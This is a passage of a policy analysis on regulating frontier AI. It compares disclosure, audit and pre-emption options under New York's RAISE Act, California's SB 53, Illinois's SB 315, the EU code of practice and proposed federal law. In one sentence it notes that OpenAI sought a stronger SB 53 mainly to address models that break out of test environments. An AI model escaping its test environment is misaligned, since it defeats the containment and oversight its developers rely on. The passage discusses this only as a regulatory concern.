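The quickest route is a regulation under section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act. That section authorises the office that administers the act to make regulations and says it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that facilitate safety and transparency. The act's findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". A developer could object that the examples in section 1429 are modest, such as sending frameworks to the office, and that legislators had repealed a stricter act. The office would have the stronger argument if it required only factual entries about safeguards against catastrophic risk. Its argument would be weaker if it also covered cyberattacks directed by people, which the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes.

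The office would also have to address confidentiality. The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, but not a new filing on known limits. The name of the language in which the safeguard is weak would stay confidential only if one of the state's general exemptions covered it.

California has no equivalent power, so its legislature would have to amend SB 53. It could start from the clause on limitations in the July 2025 draft, but the trade groups that opposed that text would presumably oppose it again. OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53, though mainly to deal with models that break out of test environments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and quotes Governor Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

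Illinois has gone furthest on verification with SB 315, which passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

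What the auditor checks matters more than how much information it can access. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's section on frameworks, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an audit of risks and mitigations. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor could pass developer B after confirming only that its committee had met, because B's framework promised nothing more than a committee review. The public would get a "high-level summary" of the audit, and many readers might take a pass as proof that the safeguards work. Illinois could avoid this by requiring auditors to confirm that a developer's list of known weaknesses is complete.

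In Europe, the code already requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office. Without changing the code, the office could publish a template that lists the items in the model clause, which would make it harder to give vague answers. Giving the public more information would probably require revising the code, and the drafters cut public disclosure in 2025 because they doubted that the AI Act allowed it. The code's first review is due by about mid-2027.

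A federal law could create a single nationwide duty, or it could pre-empt (override) state laws with something weaker. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes three federal initiatives from early June 2026: a White House executive order, a blueprint from OpenAI, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the building blocks for a national framework. If Congress copied what these laws have in common, the federal law would also rely on summaries, and if it broadly pre-empted state law too, New York could no longer require more.

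ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that a federal law should override state laws only narrowly, and only if it meets minimum conditions. It also recommends that the government provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet. That would affect Illinois, whose law relies on private auditors from 2028.

### The case for leaving the laws as they are

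The best argument for waiting is that the laws are too new to judge. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A list of required tests written in 2024 would probably have missed some of the attacks that matter now.

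SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. According to the Carnegie report, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The Carnegie report also calls for stronger evaluation of models and for governments to receive enough information about serious incidents, and it treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make.

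Another, more sceptical case for restraint draws on *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), which argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within a country, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. This argument is weaker against a disclosure rule than against a ban or a licence, because disclosure doesn't stop anyone from building a model. But a state's rule wouldn't reach a foreign developer whose model people can download, and attackers could choose that model.

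Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly drafted law that loses in court may set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. In both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, the appeals court blocked parts of the law and sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the rest could stand without them.

These are good reasons to be cautious about requiring long lists of tests and predictions, but weaker reasons to let developers omit weaknesses they already know about, because waiting will produce little evidence on safeguards if the reports don't contain it. New York could start with a regulation that covered only known, unrepaired weaknesses and untested conditions. If a court struck down the regulation, the act's severability clause should protect the rest of the act. If the entries proved useless or dangerous, the office could repeal the regulation without a legislative vote.
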